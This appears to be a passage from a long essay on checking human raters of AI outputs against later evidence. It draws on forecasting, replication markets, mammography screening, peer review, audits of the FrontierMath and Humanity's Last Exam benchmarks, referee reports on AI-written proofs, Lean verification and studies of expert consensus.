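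Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower figures for the project's forecasting polls. Forecasters' ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 and 0.44. At a correlation of 0.4, someone who was two standard deviations better than average one year would typically be 0.8 standard deviations better the next. Another analysis divided the questions at random into two sets, and forecasters' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75. Some of the superforecasters' lasting advantage may also have come from working in elite teams, which make people more accurate.

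Even the lower correlations are stronger than those for credentials. Education correlated with accuracy at only 0.03 and 0.13 in the studies Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed. This supports Goldman's view that track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. But forecasting differs from finding flaws. Most forecasting questions will soon have an answer that everyone accepts, and a forecaster can get one wrong through bad luck, while an invalid step in a proof is already invalid when the rater checks it.

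### Forecasts of which studies will replicate

Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is closer to a rater's job, because the forecaster has to notice weaknesses in work that reviewers accepted. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) invited people to forecast whether 28 replications of classic psychology experiments would succeed, meaning that they would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Participants first stated probabilities in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated.

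Sixteen of the 28 studies (57%) replicated. The markets had predicted 70% and the survey 65%. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey averages, but with only 28 studies the survey's true correlation could be zero. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and advise caution. They cite earlier projects that found a correlation of 0.58 for markets.

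A much larger programme, SCORE, published its main results in April 2026. Its researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them by the most common criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Two groups had collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, one through surveys and markets and the other through structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Both sets ranked a paper that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. The markets classified 73% of the papers correctly and the discussion groups 68%. None of the three automated systems in the programme was consistently effective.

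So experts can partly see which findings are weak before anyone repeats the work. However, the markets' 73% is based on 37 results, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. These are also group forecasts, and a market price can't show whether a trader who bet against everyone else had found a real weakness. A developer would have to score each person's forecasts and reasons.

The forecasts also need to beat simpler alternatives. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market forecasts for 70 studies with predictive power, a statistical measure that requires no trading. The market forecasts were too optimistic, while predictive power predicted the outcomes well. A rater of AI outputs should likewise have to do better than a simple rule, such as flagging the longest proofs.

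### Radiologists and later cancers

BreastScreen Norway has two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it, with a third colleague if necessary, and decide whether to recall the woman for tests. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after they were screened this way.

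The screening detected 3,024 cancers, of which 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A rule that required two flags would have missed all 697. But most lone flags were false alarms. The study's figures imply that only one radiologist flagged about 35,800 women, and that recalls found cancer in 2% of them. Recalls found cancer in 16% of the women whom both radiologists flagged.

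Only time could show whether the flags dismissed in discussion had been right. About 4 in 1,000 women with a dismissed flag developed cancer before the next screening, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 women whom both radiologists had passed. After adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, the odds of cancer were 2.4 times as high for women with a dismissed flag.

Some of the radiologists whose flags were dismissed had probably seen an early cancer. But the odds of a later cancer were also 1.8 times as high among women whom the programme had recalled without finding cancer, so part of the increase may come from breasts that look suspicious and also carry a higher risk. Martiniussen and colleagues counted cancers by woman, not by breast, so a later cancer may not have been where the radiologist saw something. Giving a radiologist credit for a dismissed flag would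 require comparing its recorded location with that of the later tumour.

Screening also provides some evidence on whether tests with known answers predict performance on real cases. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 British readers with their detection and recall rates over three years. Readers who were good at both finding cancers and avoiding unnecessary recalls in practice scored higher on the test than readers who were poor at both. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found a correlation of 0.69 between their sensitivity on the test and the change in their real detection rate. These results are encouraging for testing raters with planted flaws, although radiologists look for a known disease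 and raters of AI outputs may meet new kinds of error.

### Peer reviewers and later citations

In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs, looked up the papers' citations about seven years later for *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

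Among accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the reviewers' scores and later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

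Citation counts are a poor way to check whether a reviewer was right about a flaw. Researchers can cite a paper hundreds of times for a useful idea despite a gap in one of its proofs, or ignore a flawless paper on an unpopular subject. A developer who later scored raters by popularity would reward them for predicting what people like.

### From quick answers to slow ones

Developers most need help with outputs whose flaws may take years to surface, but a rater's record will consist mostly of outputs that somebody could quickly confirm as flawed or sound. The forecasting evidence has the same limitation. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the tournament's questions were about events a few weeks to several months ahead.

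In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, calibration on short-term questions correlated with calibration on long-term ones at 0.53, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. Skill also carried over between subjects, though less strongly, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.31 between questions inside and outside an expert's speciality. An expert who does well on short-term questions is therefore likely to be better than average on long-term ones, but by a smaller margin.

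The transfer may be weaker for flaws, because the ones found first are probably easier to see. Suppose half of the flaws in a batch are obvious and are discovered within a month, while the rest are subtle and take years. One rater catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, and another catches 70% and 60%. The first rater leads by 90% to 70% after a month, but the second leads by 65% to 50% once all the flaws are known.

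Errors also tend to be confirmed sooner than correct work. A single counterexample can refute a proof in an afternoon, but confirming the whole proof takes longer. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts within a day. A rater who had flagged all 722 would have had three confirmed flags by then and hardly any proven false alarms. To avoid rewarding such a rater, a developer should score raters at the deadline rather than as each answer arrives, and have someone check a sample of the outputs that are still unresolved.

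The best way to test whether a rater's record on quickly settled outputs transfers to slow ones is to pay specialists to settle some of the slow ones early. The developer can pick these at random from outputs that would otherwise stay unsettled for years, and have the specialists check them line by line or formalise them in Lean. If the rater does about as well on this sample as on the quick outputs, the developer has good reason to trust her on the rest of the slow ones. He can't run this test on questions that no amount of money would settle, so there he has to rely on their resemblance to questions that people have settled.

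### When the verifier can be wrong

Even a good verifier can badly distort a rater's score. Suppose specialists check all 1,000 outputs in the example, catching 90% of flaws and wrongly reporting flaws in 2% of sound outputs. They report about 37 flaws among the rater's 78 flags and about 27 among the 922 outputs she passed, but 18 of those 27 are mistakes. Her sensitivity then appears to be 37 out of 64, or about 57%, although it is really 80%.

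If the developer knows the verifier's error rates, and the verifier's mistakes are independent of hers, he can correct the counts:

true flaws = (reported flaws − false alarm rate × outputs checked) ÷ (verifier's sensitivity − false alarm rate)

This gives (27.2 − 0.02 × 922) ÷ 0.88, or 10, for the passed outputs, which is the right number, and 40 for the flagged outputs. But the correction fails if the verifier shares a blind spot with the rater's colleagues, since the verifier will then reject the flags that only she could raise. Choosing a verifier with different training reduces this risk. It also helps to show the verifier her reason for each flag, because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and to hide her name and her colleagues' verdicts.

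Replications can also give the wrong answer. Chandrashekar and colleagues told participants that each replication would have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If the true effect is half that size, the chance falls to about 44%. A forecaster who correctly thought that an effect was real but exaggerated would then lose points more often than not. This is a realistic worry, because the average effect in SCORE's replications was less than half the original.

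Some cancers that appear after a screening are new, so *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* recommends reviewing each case before calling it a miss. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to radiologists who knew what to look for. If 25% of the 162 later cancers in the Danish study had been visible, counting only those as misses would have raised the programme's sensitivity from 72% to 91%. An AI output can also become wrong after a rater passes it, for example when medical guidelines change, so the verifier should judge it by what was known when it was rated.

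Developers often send a second verifier the cases where the rater and the first verifier disagree. If they send only those cases, every reversal of the first verifier's decision raises the rater's score, and any mistakes the rater and first verifier share go undetected. The second verifier should therefore also receive a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, without being told which ones they are.

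## Expert-checked AI benchmarks and proofs that were checked again

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key. Its makers usually ask experts to review the key before release. If someone later checks the same questions more thoroughly, the comparison shows how many errors the experts missed. Mathematicians have also rechecked AI-written proofs that earlier checkers had passed. The errors in these cases are real, not planted, but the later check can be wrong too.

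### FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians helped the research organisation Epoch AI write FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can compare with the key, and a guess should have less than a 1% chance of being right. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviewers then checked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

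Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the organisation had estimated an error rate of 7% at release, and that in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Eight months later it released a new version, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, so 42% had contained errors.

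Bad luck in sampling is not a plausible explanation. If the second reviewers had been able to see errors in 42% of the problems, even a sample of only 40 would have contained about 17 such problems, and the chance of finding 2 or fewer would be less than one in a million. Epoch AI also added problems after the 2024 check, including 50 especially hard ones called Tier 4. Tier 4 did not raise the overall rate, because the revision affected 38% of Tier 4 and 43% of the rest.

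The second reviewers may have missed most of the errors. If they faced the same error rate and used the same standard as the 2026 reviewers, they found only about 12% of the errors (0.05 ÷ 0.42). A reviewer who reads the author's solution can easily make the same mistake. Similarly, in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who saw GPT-4's answers first rarely caught its errors. AI systems had solved less than 2% of the problems in 2024, but by 2026 reviewers could also compare the answer key with AI systems' answers.

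Alternatively, the 2026 reviewers may have counted smaller faults. The changelog does not sort the errors by seriousness, but older results suggest that some were minor. Epoch AI reported that by October 2025, AI models had matched the answer key at least once on 165 of the 290 private problems outside Tier 4. Since guesses almost never succeed, a match is good evidence that the answer is right. Only 125 problems had no match, yet the revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems outside Tier 4. If all of those errors had made the answer wrong, nearly every unmatched problem would have to be faulty. Some corrections probably concerned lesser faults, such as ambiguous wording that a good solver could still interpret correctly. This argument is not conclusive, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author.

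The most serious errors were presumably in the 12 problems Epoch AI removed. Seven of these came from the 50 problems in Tier 4 and five from the other 300, so the problems hardest to solve may also have been the hardest to repair.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, criticised how the organisers selected them. Question writers had to show that leading AI models got a question wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify the full justification of an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

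Accepting only questions that AI models get wrong also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, which the models never match, and that the models fail 20% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 questions with wrong keys and 190 sound ones would be accepted, so the share with wrong keys would rise from 5% to 21%.

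FutureHouse had biology and chemistry experts check the text-only questions in those subjects, and concluded that published research directly contradicts 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, of which scientists have only ever made a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and that published lists of the noble gases in terrestrial matter omit it.

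The organisers then ran their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. They added that the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Their rule therefore left 7% of the questions unflagged even though at least one expert had objected to the answer, and these were more than a quarter of all disputed questions. The percentages do not show whether the dissenters were right. The organisers noted that the single-dissenter rule is close to FutureHouse's method, so the choice of rule may account for more than half of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

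Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reference solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Experts inside the project then ruled on each question and passed 668 unchanged. When a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the internal experts settled the final version. They revised 1,143 questions this way, and the project classed the other 689 as uncertain.

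| Who checked | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| The organisers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree, by the organisers' rule | 18% |
| The organisers | The same subset | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts revised the question, answer or reference solution | 46% |
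| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts could not establish whether the question is valid | 28% |

The 46% includes questions where only the reference solution was faulty, so it is not the share of wrong answers. Some of the revisions also depend on how one interprets the question. One question is about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run the algorithm on real hardware might reasonably defend the original.

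One reason for placing a question in the uncertain group is unresolved disagreement between experts. This is more honest than forcing a decision, but if one expert saw a real flaw and could not convince the others, the question could end up in that group with her objection unconfirmed. Results varied widely by subject. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided.

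On questions whose wording or answer changed in the revised version, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. This supports the corrections, since a mistaken correction would seldom match a model's own solution. But Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers as part of the evidence for deciding what was wrong, so the agreement is not independent. Reviewers who deferred to the models too readily would have produced a similar increase.

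### How the First Proof referees graded 39 solutions

A reviewer of a proof has to judge the whole argument, not only the answer. For the second batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems, which produced 39 solutions. Each problem had three referees, who met at Harvard in June 2026. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then read the referees' reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

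| Grade | Meaning | Editors' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to choose between the grades. The editors told them to grade a solution with a mathematical error or gap as "minor revisions" if they would trust a specialist to fix it without reviewing the correction, and as "major revisions" otherwise. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. This standard is fairly concrete, though it still depends on how far referees trust other specialists.

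Some of the flaws were subtle. One solution was a flawed proof of a true statement, that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. The proof used a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there can be exceptions in a set of probability zero. The editors said a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection. In another solution, the referees refuted a key lemma by constructing a counterexample.

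A step that a referee questioned could also turn out to be sound. One referee noted an unclear step in a solution to a geometry problem, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The editors still asked for minor revisions, mainly because the solution reproduced a mathematician's published arguments without citing him. Scoring the referee by that verdict alone would count the objection as confirmed.

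Grades can also hide the flaws that referees noticed, so one has to read the reports to find out who noticed what. Two referees of a solution in computability theory agreed that the mathematics was correct, but one asked for minor revisions and the other called the solution essentially flawless. The second referee had noticed that a summary in the middle of the proof was "at best misleading" and perhaps false, but considered it harmless because no later step relied on it.

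The referees debated whether to reject or ask for major revisions to a solution about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence. They agreed that it had a major gap, because it treated an unproved claim as a known fact and supported it with false citations. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. As with Aletheia's eighth proof, they disagreed about how to classify the gap. The editors rejected the solution.

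The editors told the referees to make their own judgements, but the referees could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their reports are not fully independent. They also had only a few days, so a longer check could still find errors in some of the 17 solutions that passed.

A third batch followed in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees graded each submission on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. The system ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to submit solutions to five problems and received 0 for each. Because a bad proof could score as low as −1, a system could do better by withholding it than by submitting it.

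The same paper tests another AI system on these problems, but a language model only compared that system's results with the published answers and did not review the proofs. This check would have passed the solution about the random process because its conclusion was right.

### A test that leaves out the disputed proofs

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the second batch into a benchmark for AI systems that look for errors. On the advice of First Proof's organisers, they dropped one system whose proofs each contained many errors. They then kept only solutions that every referee had found essentially flawless or that every referee thought needed major revisions or worse. This left 16 of the 39, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

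This is a sensible way to get a dependable answer key, but it removes the cases most useful for studying a dissenting rater. The editors' verdicts imply that the 13 solutions dropped at this step had all passed, usually with minor revisions. They include the proof with the false summary and the one with the unclear step. A checker could therefore do well on the benchmark even if it can't tell a harmless omission from a real gap. The benchmark also has only three correct proofs, so it provides almost no evidence of how often a checker rejects sound work.

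Referees identified 24 errors in the flawed proofs. Barkallah and colleagues broke each proof into small parts, each with its own premises and conclusion, and had an AI model check the parts separately. One run found 66% of the errors, and about 77% of the errors it reported matched one on the referees' list. A model that read the whole proof found 54% of the errors.

The remaining 23% count as false alarms because Barkallah and colleagues assume that the list is complete. This is doubtful, since a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to keep looking. Barkallah and colleagues are more cautious about another benchmark in the same paper, which consists of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction to a specific result. They acknowledge that an unmatched report on this benchmark may describe a real error that the papers' authors never noticed or disclosed.

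### Audits of OpenAI's proofs

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 have been examined more publicly. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of them. After the auditors withdrew their objection about the missing overbar, no confirmed error in a main result remained. This is favourable evidence, but three of the ten results had only one assessment each, and some assessors did not check every part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki also state that they are not independent of the reports they summarise.

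The two assessors disagreed about the eighth result, which concerns the volumes of certain convex bodies. One recommended minor revisions. The other found no counterexample but recommended major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki class the result as incompletely verified and warn against averaging the two recommendations. That seems right, because the stricter assessor named specific passages, and the way to settle the matter is to write those passages out in full.

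Later research has confirmed some of the conclusions without settling whether OpenAI's proofs are sound. The seventh result shows that a problem about finding the nearest point in a lattice is hard to solve even approximately. A later preprint by Song claims a much stronger version. If that version is correct and uses matching definitions, it would imply OpenAI's theorem. But Song's work does not check OpenAI's argument, and a true theorem can have a faulty proof, so a rater who had flagged a gap in the argument would be no less likely to be right.

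*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, the program that found the error in the Manin constant proof, also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven other OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had overlooked these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. The preprints appear to come from the October release of 722 manuscripts, so this result differs sharply from the audit of the ten August results without contradicting it. This is the developers' own claim, and their summary doesn't say how many of OSVerify's objections the experts rejected. Eleven confirmed mistakes would be impressive if OSVerify had reported 12 in total, but not if it had reported 500.

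*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses this problem with OSVerify, which uses one component to search widely for possible errors and another to check whether each reported error is substantial. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives results for OSVerify on 94 solutions to First Proof problems. With a fairly weak AI model and settings that allowed it to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones. A majority vote of 16 separate judgements by the same model rejected 36%. A team of human raters could divide the work in the same way, with one person looking for possible errors and another checking them.

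The *Notes* also describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error, and another AI system repaired it. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof. The three reviews used ChatGPT and Codex, both OpenAI products, so they may well have been prone to missing the same errors.

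### What a machine-checked proof settles

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. This looks like the ideal way to verify later whether a rater was right to flag a flaw in a proof, because fatigue and colleagues' opinions don't affect the check.

But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it was given. An accepted proof shows that this statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues explain in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics. People still have to check that the statement means what its author intended.

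Lean's kernel can correctly accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means. For example, the claim that a − b is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 3 − 5 = −2. But it is easy to prove in Lean if a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A reader who took this proof as a fact about ordinary subtraction would be wrong. In research mathematics, a similar mismatch may be in a definition that depends on dozens of others.

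Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the statement in Lean from the theorem in the paper, and both from the achievement that the announcement describes. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten of its August results, and its records list no unproved steps in the main ones. Reviewers still had to compare the statements with the paper, and to ask whether each result was new. What a Lean proof does for a rater therefore depends on what she flagged:

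| The rater's objection | What an accepted Lean proof settles |
|---|---|
| The theorem is false | She is wrong, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem |
| A step in the written proof does not follow | Nothing, unless the Lean proof follows the same steps |
| The formal statement differs from the theorem in the paper | Nothing; a person has to compare them |
| The result is not new | Nothing; a person has to search the literature |

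The second row matters most for subtle flaws. An AI system that writes the Lean proof may silently repair a gap in the paper or take another route to the same theorem. The rater who flagged the gap was then correct, but a developer who treated the Lean proof as the answer key would record a false alarm. A fairer test is to formalise the disputed step on its own, using only the facts the paper has established by that point. If the step is false, the rater was right. If it is true but takes three pages to prove, the developer again has to decide whether an omission of that size counts as a flaw. Failing to formalise the step proves little, because Lean's libraries may lack the necessary background.

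Formal proofs are also becoming too long for people to read. The *Notes* report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is about 230,000 lines long. They also report that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in reportedly 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note. If Lean's kernel accepts such a proof, reviewers can concentrate on the final statement, the definitions behind it and any added axioms. The useful rater is then someone who notices that a definition is subtly wrong, and as with any other flaw, she can be the only one who notices.

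### Judging one reviewer from a later check

Even a thorough re-check of a benchmark reveals little about how well its original reviewers found errors, because it covers only the errors they missed. Estimating their sensitivity also requires a record of the errors they caught. FrontierMath's reviewers missed 147 faulty problems, which is 42% of the benchmark but not necessarily 42% of the faulty problems they reviewed. If they had caught 441 others before release, they would have found 75% of all the faulty problems, and if they had caught 49, they would have found 25%.

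The figures also combine everyone's work, so they don't show whether any FrontierMath reviewer correctly objected to a problem in 2024 but was overruled. Identifying such a reviewer would require the original reviews, with names or at least stable identifiers, and a way to match each objection to the later correction.

Some authors name the person who found an error. In one of the revision notes that Barkallah and colleagues collected, the authors thank N. Tedesco for pointing out a mistake in the calculations for a lemma. This is a confirmed flag from a named person, but nobody records the errors Tedesco missed in other papers or any objections that authors ignored, so the note can't be used to estimate Tedesco's sensitivity or precision.

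First Proof comes closer to what a developer needs, because Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' reports as well as the editors' verdicts. If someone later finds an error in one of the 17 solutions that passed, readers can check whether any referee mentioned it. But each of the 39 solutions had only two or three referees, so there are between 78 and 117 reports. That is about three per referee, far too few to estimate any referee's accuracy.

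Such records become useful if the same referees return for later batches and keep the same identifier. The organisers would also need to re-check a random sample of solutions, including some that nobody disputed, to avoid verification bias. Each referee should submit a report before talking to the others, because a flag she withdraws during discussion will not appear in the record, even if it was right.

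## Convergence of expert judgement over time

Experts sometimes settle a dispute about an AI output before the right answer is known. Over months or years, those who approved the output come to agree with the rater who flagged it, or she withdraws the flag. A developer then has to decide how strongly their agreement suggests that they are right.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light. Several people might measure it by different methods, such as timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons or bouncing light off mirrors in a laboratory. Their results would differ at first, but Peirce expected them to converge as each person improved their method.

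A developer can see what experts agree on now, but not what they would agree on at the end of inquiry. Peirce accepted this difference. He allowed that human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely, or lead everyone to accept an arbitrary belief for as long as the human race lasts, but he denied that this would make the belief true. So even on his view, a panel that agrees today may be wrong. Its agreement is evidence for a judgement only if the panel would have been less likely to agree on that judgement if it were false.

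### When shared evidence brings people together

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under certain conditions, people with different beliefs will come to make the same forecasts. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the result as agreement among all people who are rational and "not too opinionated" and who share enough data.

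QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact conditions. Two people, P and Q, watch the same endless series of observations and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Anything that P considers impossible must also be impossible according to Q. Then, with probability 1 by Q's lights, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event A shrinks towards zero:

max |P(A, given the data so far) − Q(A, given the data so far)| → 0

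If P and Q rule out exactly the same events, both of them expect this to happen.

The proof uses the probability of the data so far under Q divided by its probability under P. Under these conditions, this ratio settles to a positive value. Q's probability for any further run of data equals P's multiplied by the factor by which that run would change the ratio. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, this factor is close to 1, so the two forecasts are nearly the same.

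Suppose specialists keep checking a rater's flags, and four developers read the same reports on her. Each assumes that either 80% or 40% of her flags are right, so each correct flag doubles the odds in favour of 80% and each mistaken one divides them by three. The true figure is 80%. The table shows the probability that each developer gives to 80%.

| At the start | After 10 flags, 8 right | After 20 flags, 16 right | After 40 flags, 32 right |
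|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 76% | 98.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 0.08% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two developers soon agree. The third will eventually agree with them, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes, and after 40 flags he still thinks the lower figure is more likely. The fourth ruled out the true figure at the start, so no number of flags will convince him of it. If all four had considered only 20% and 40%, they would have come to agree on 40%, which is wrong.

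The theorem also requires everyone to see the same evidence. If one developer hears mainly about the rater's successes and another mainly about her false alarms, their opinions of her may diverge as they hear more reports.

The theorem applies even less well to a dispute about a proof, because it concerns observations that keep arriving, while everyone who reads a proof has the whole text from the beginning. The ideal reasoners Blackwell and Dubins describe would already know every logical consequence of the axioms, including whether each step of the proof follows. Mathematicians disagree about proofs because they lack this knowledge, and the theorem doesn't show that they will eventually agree.

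### Physicists who agreed on the wrong speed of light

Measurements of the speed of light, Peirce's own example, converged less neatly than he expected. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces their plot of measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. The values shift by far more than the error bars, and they dip so much in the 1930s and 1940s that some physicists suggested the speed of light was changing.

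In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 km/s for the speed of light, give or take 4. He remarked that the value had at last settled down after a hectic history. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, so his error was about four times his stated uncertainty. The main measurements of the period agreed to within about 10 km/s, but all were too low by more than that.

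Physicists can converge on a wrong value without anyone cheating. An experimenter who gets a surprising result looks for a fault in the apparatus, while one who gets the expected result may stop looking. If several laboratories do this, their results will cluster around the expected value even if it is wrong. Laboratories that use similar equipment may also share its faults. In the late 1940s Louis Essen measured the speed of light by a quite different method, using microwaves in a metal cavity, and got a value close to the modern one. A physicist who judged measurements by their closeness to the consensus at the time would have given Essen's a low rating, even though it was the most accurate.

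Bailey (2016) points out that researchers judge whether independent studies agree relative to the reported uncertainties, so those uncertainties need to be realistic. The same applies to raters who state how confident they are. If five raters each give a proof a 99% chance of being sound, a developer should check how often claims made with that confidence have been right before treating the close agreement as precision.

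### What discussion does to a group

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how people's estimates change when they see other people's. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a particular year. The students estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw nobody else's estimates for some questions, the group's average for others, and everyone's estimates for the rest.

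When the students saw what others thought, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the groups did not become collectively more accurate.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the true value is 100 and four people answer 40, 60, 80 and 100. After seeing each other's answers, they change them to 65, 68, 72 and 75. The average is 70 both times. The person who was exactly right is now 25 too low, and the truth lies outside the range of the group's answers. But the typical person has improved, because

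average squared error = (error of the group's average)² + variance of the answers

This falls from 1,400 (900 + 500) to 914.5 (900 + 14.5). The psychologist Simon Farrell similarly argued in a reply to Lorenz and colleagues that social influence had benefited the individuals in the crowd. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola later found (2017) that even the group's average improved in networks where everyone had equal influence, because more accurate people tended to revise their answers less.

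Exchanging opinions is often a good way to reach an answer, but it may erase the differences a developer could use to tell which rater is more perceptive.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange views with less social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again over several rounds. In an early study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, and some corrections by the researchers, they ranged from 167 to 360, though nobody has been able to check which answer was closest.

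The Delphi method has done fairly well where researchers could check the answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed 16 comparisons between Delphi groups and the simple average of people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve, less accurate in two and about equal in two. But experts can also converge because they want to fit in. Anonymity stops them from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the majority. In an experiment by Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant in the early 1970s, participants who were falsely told that their group had rated an item highly then rated it more highly themselves.

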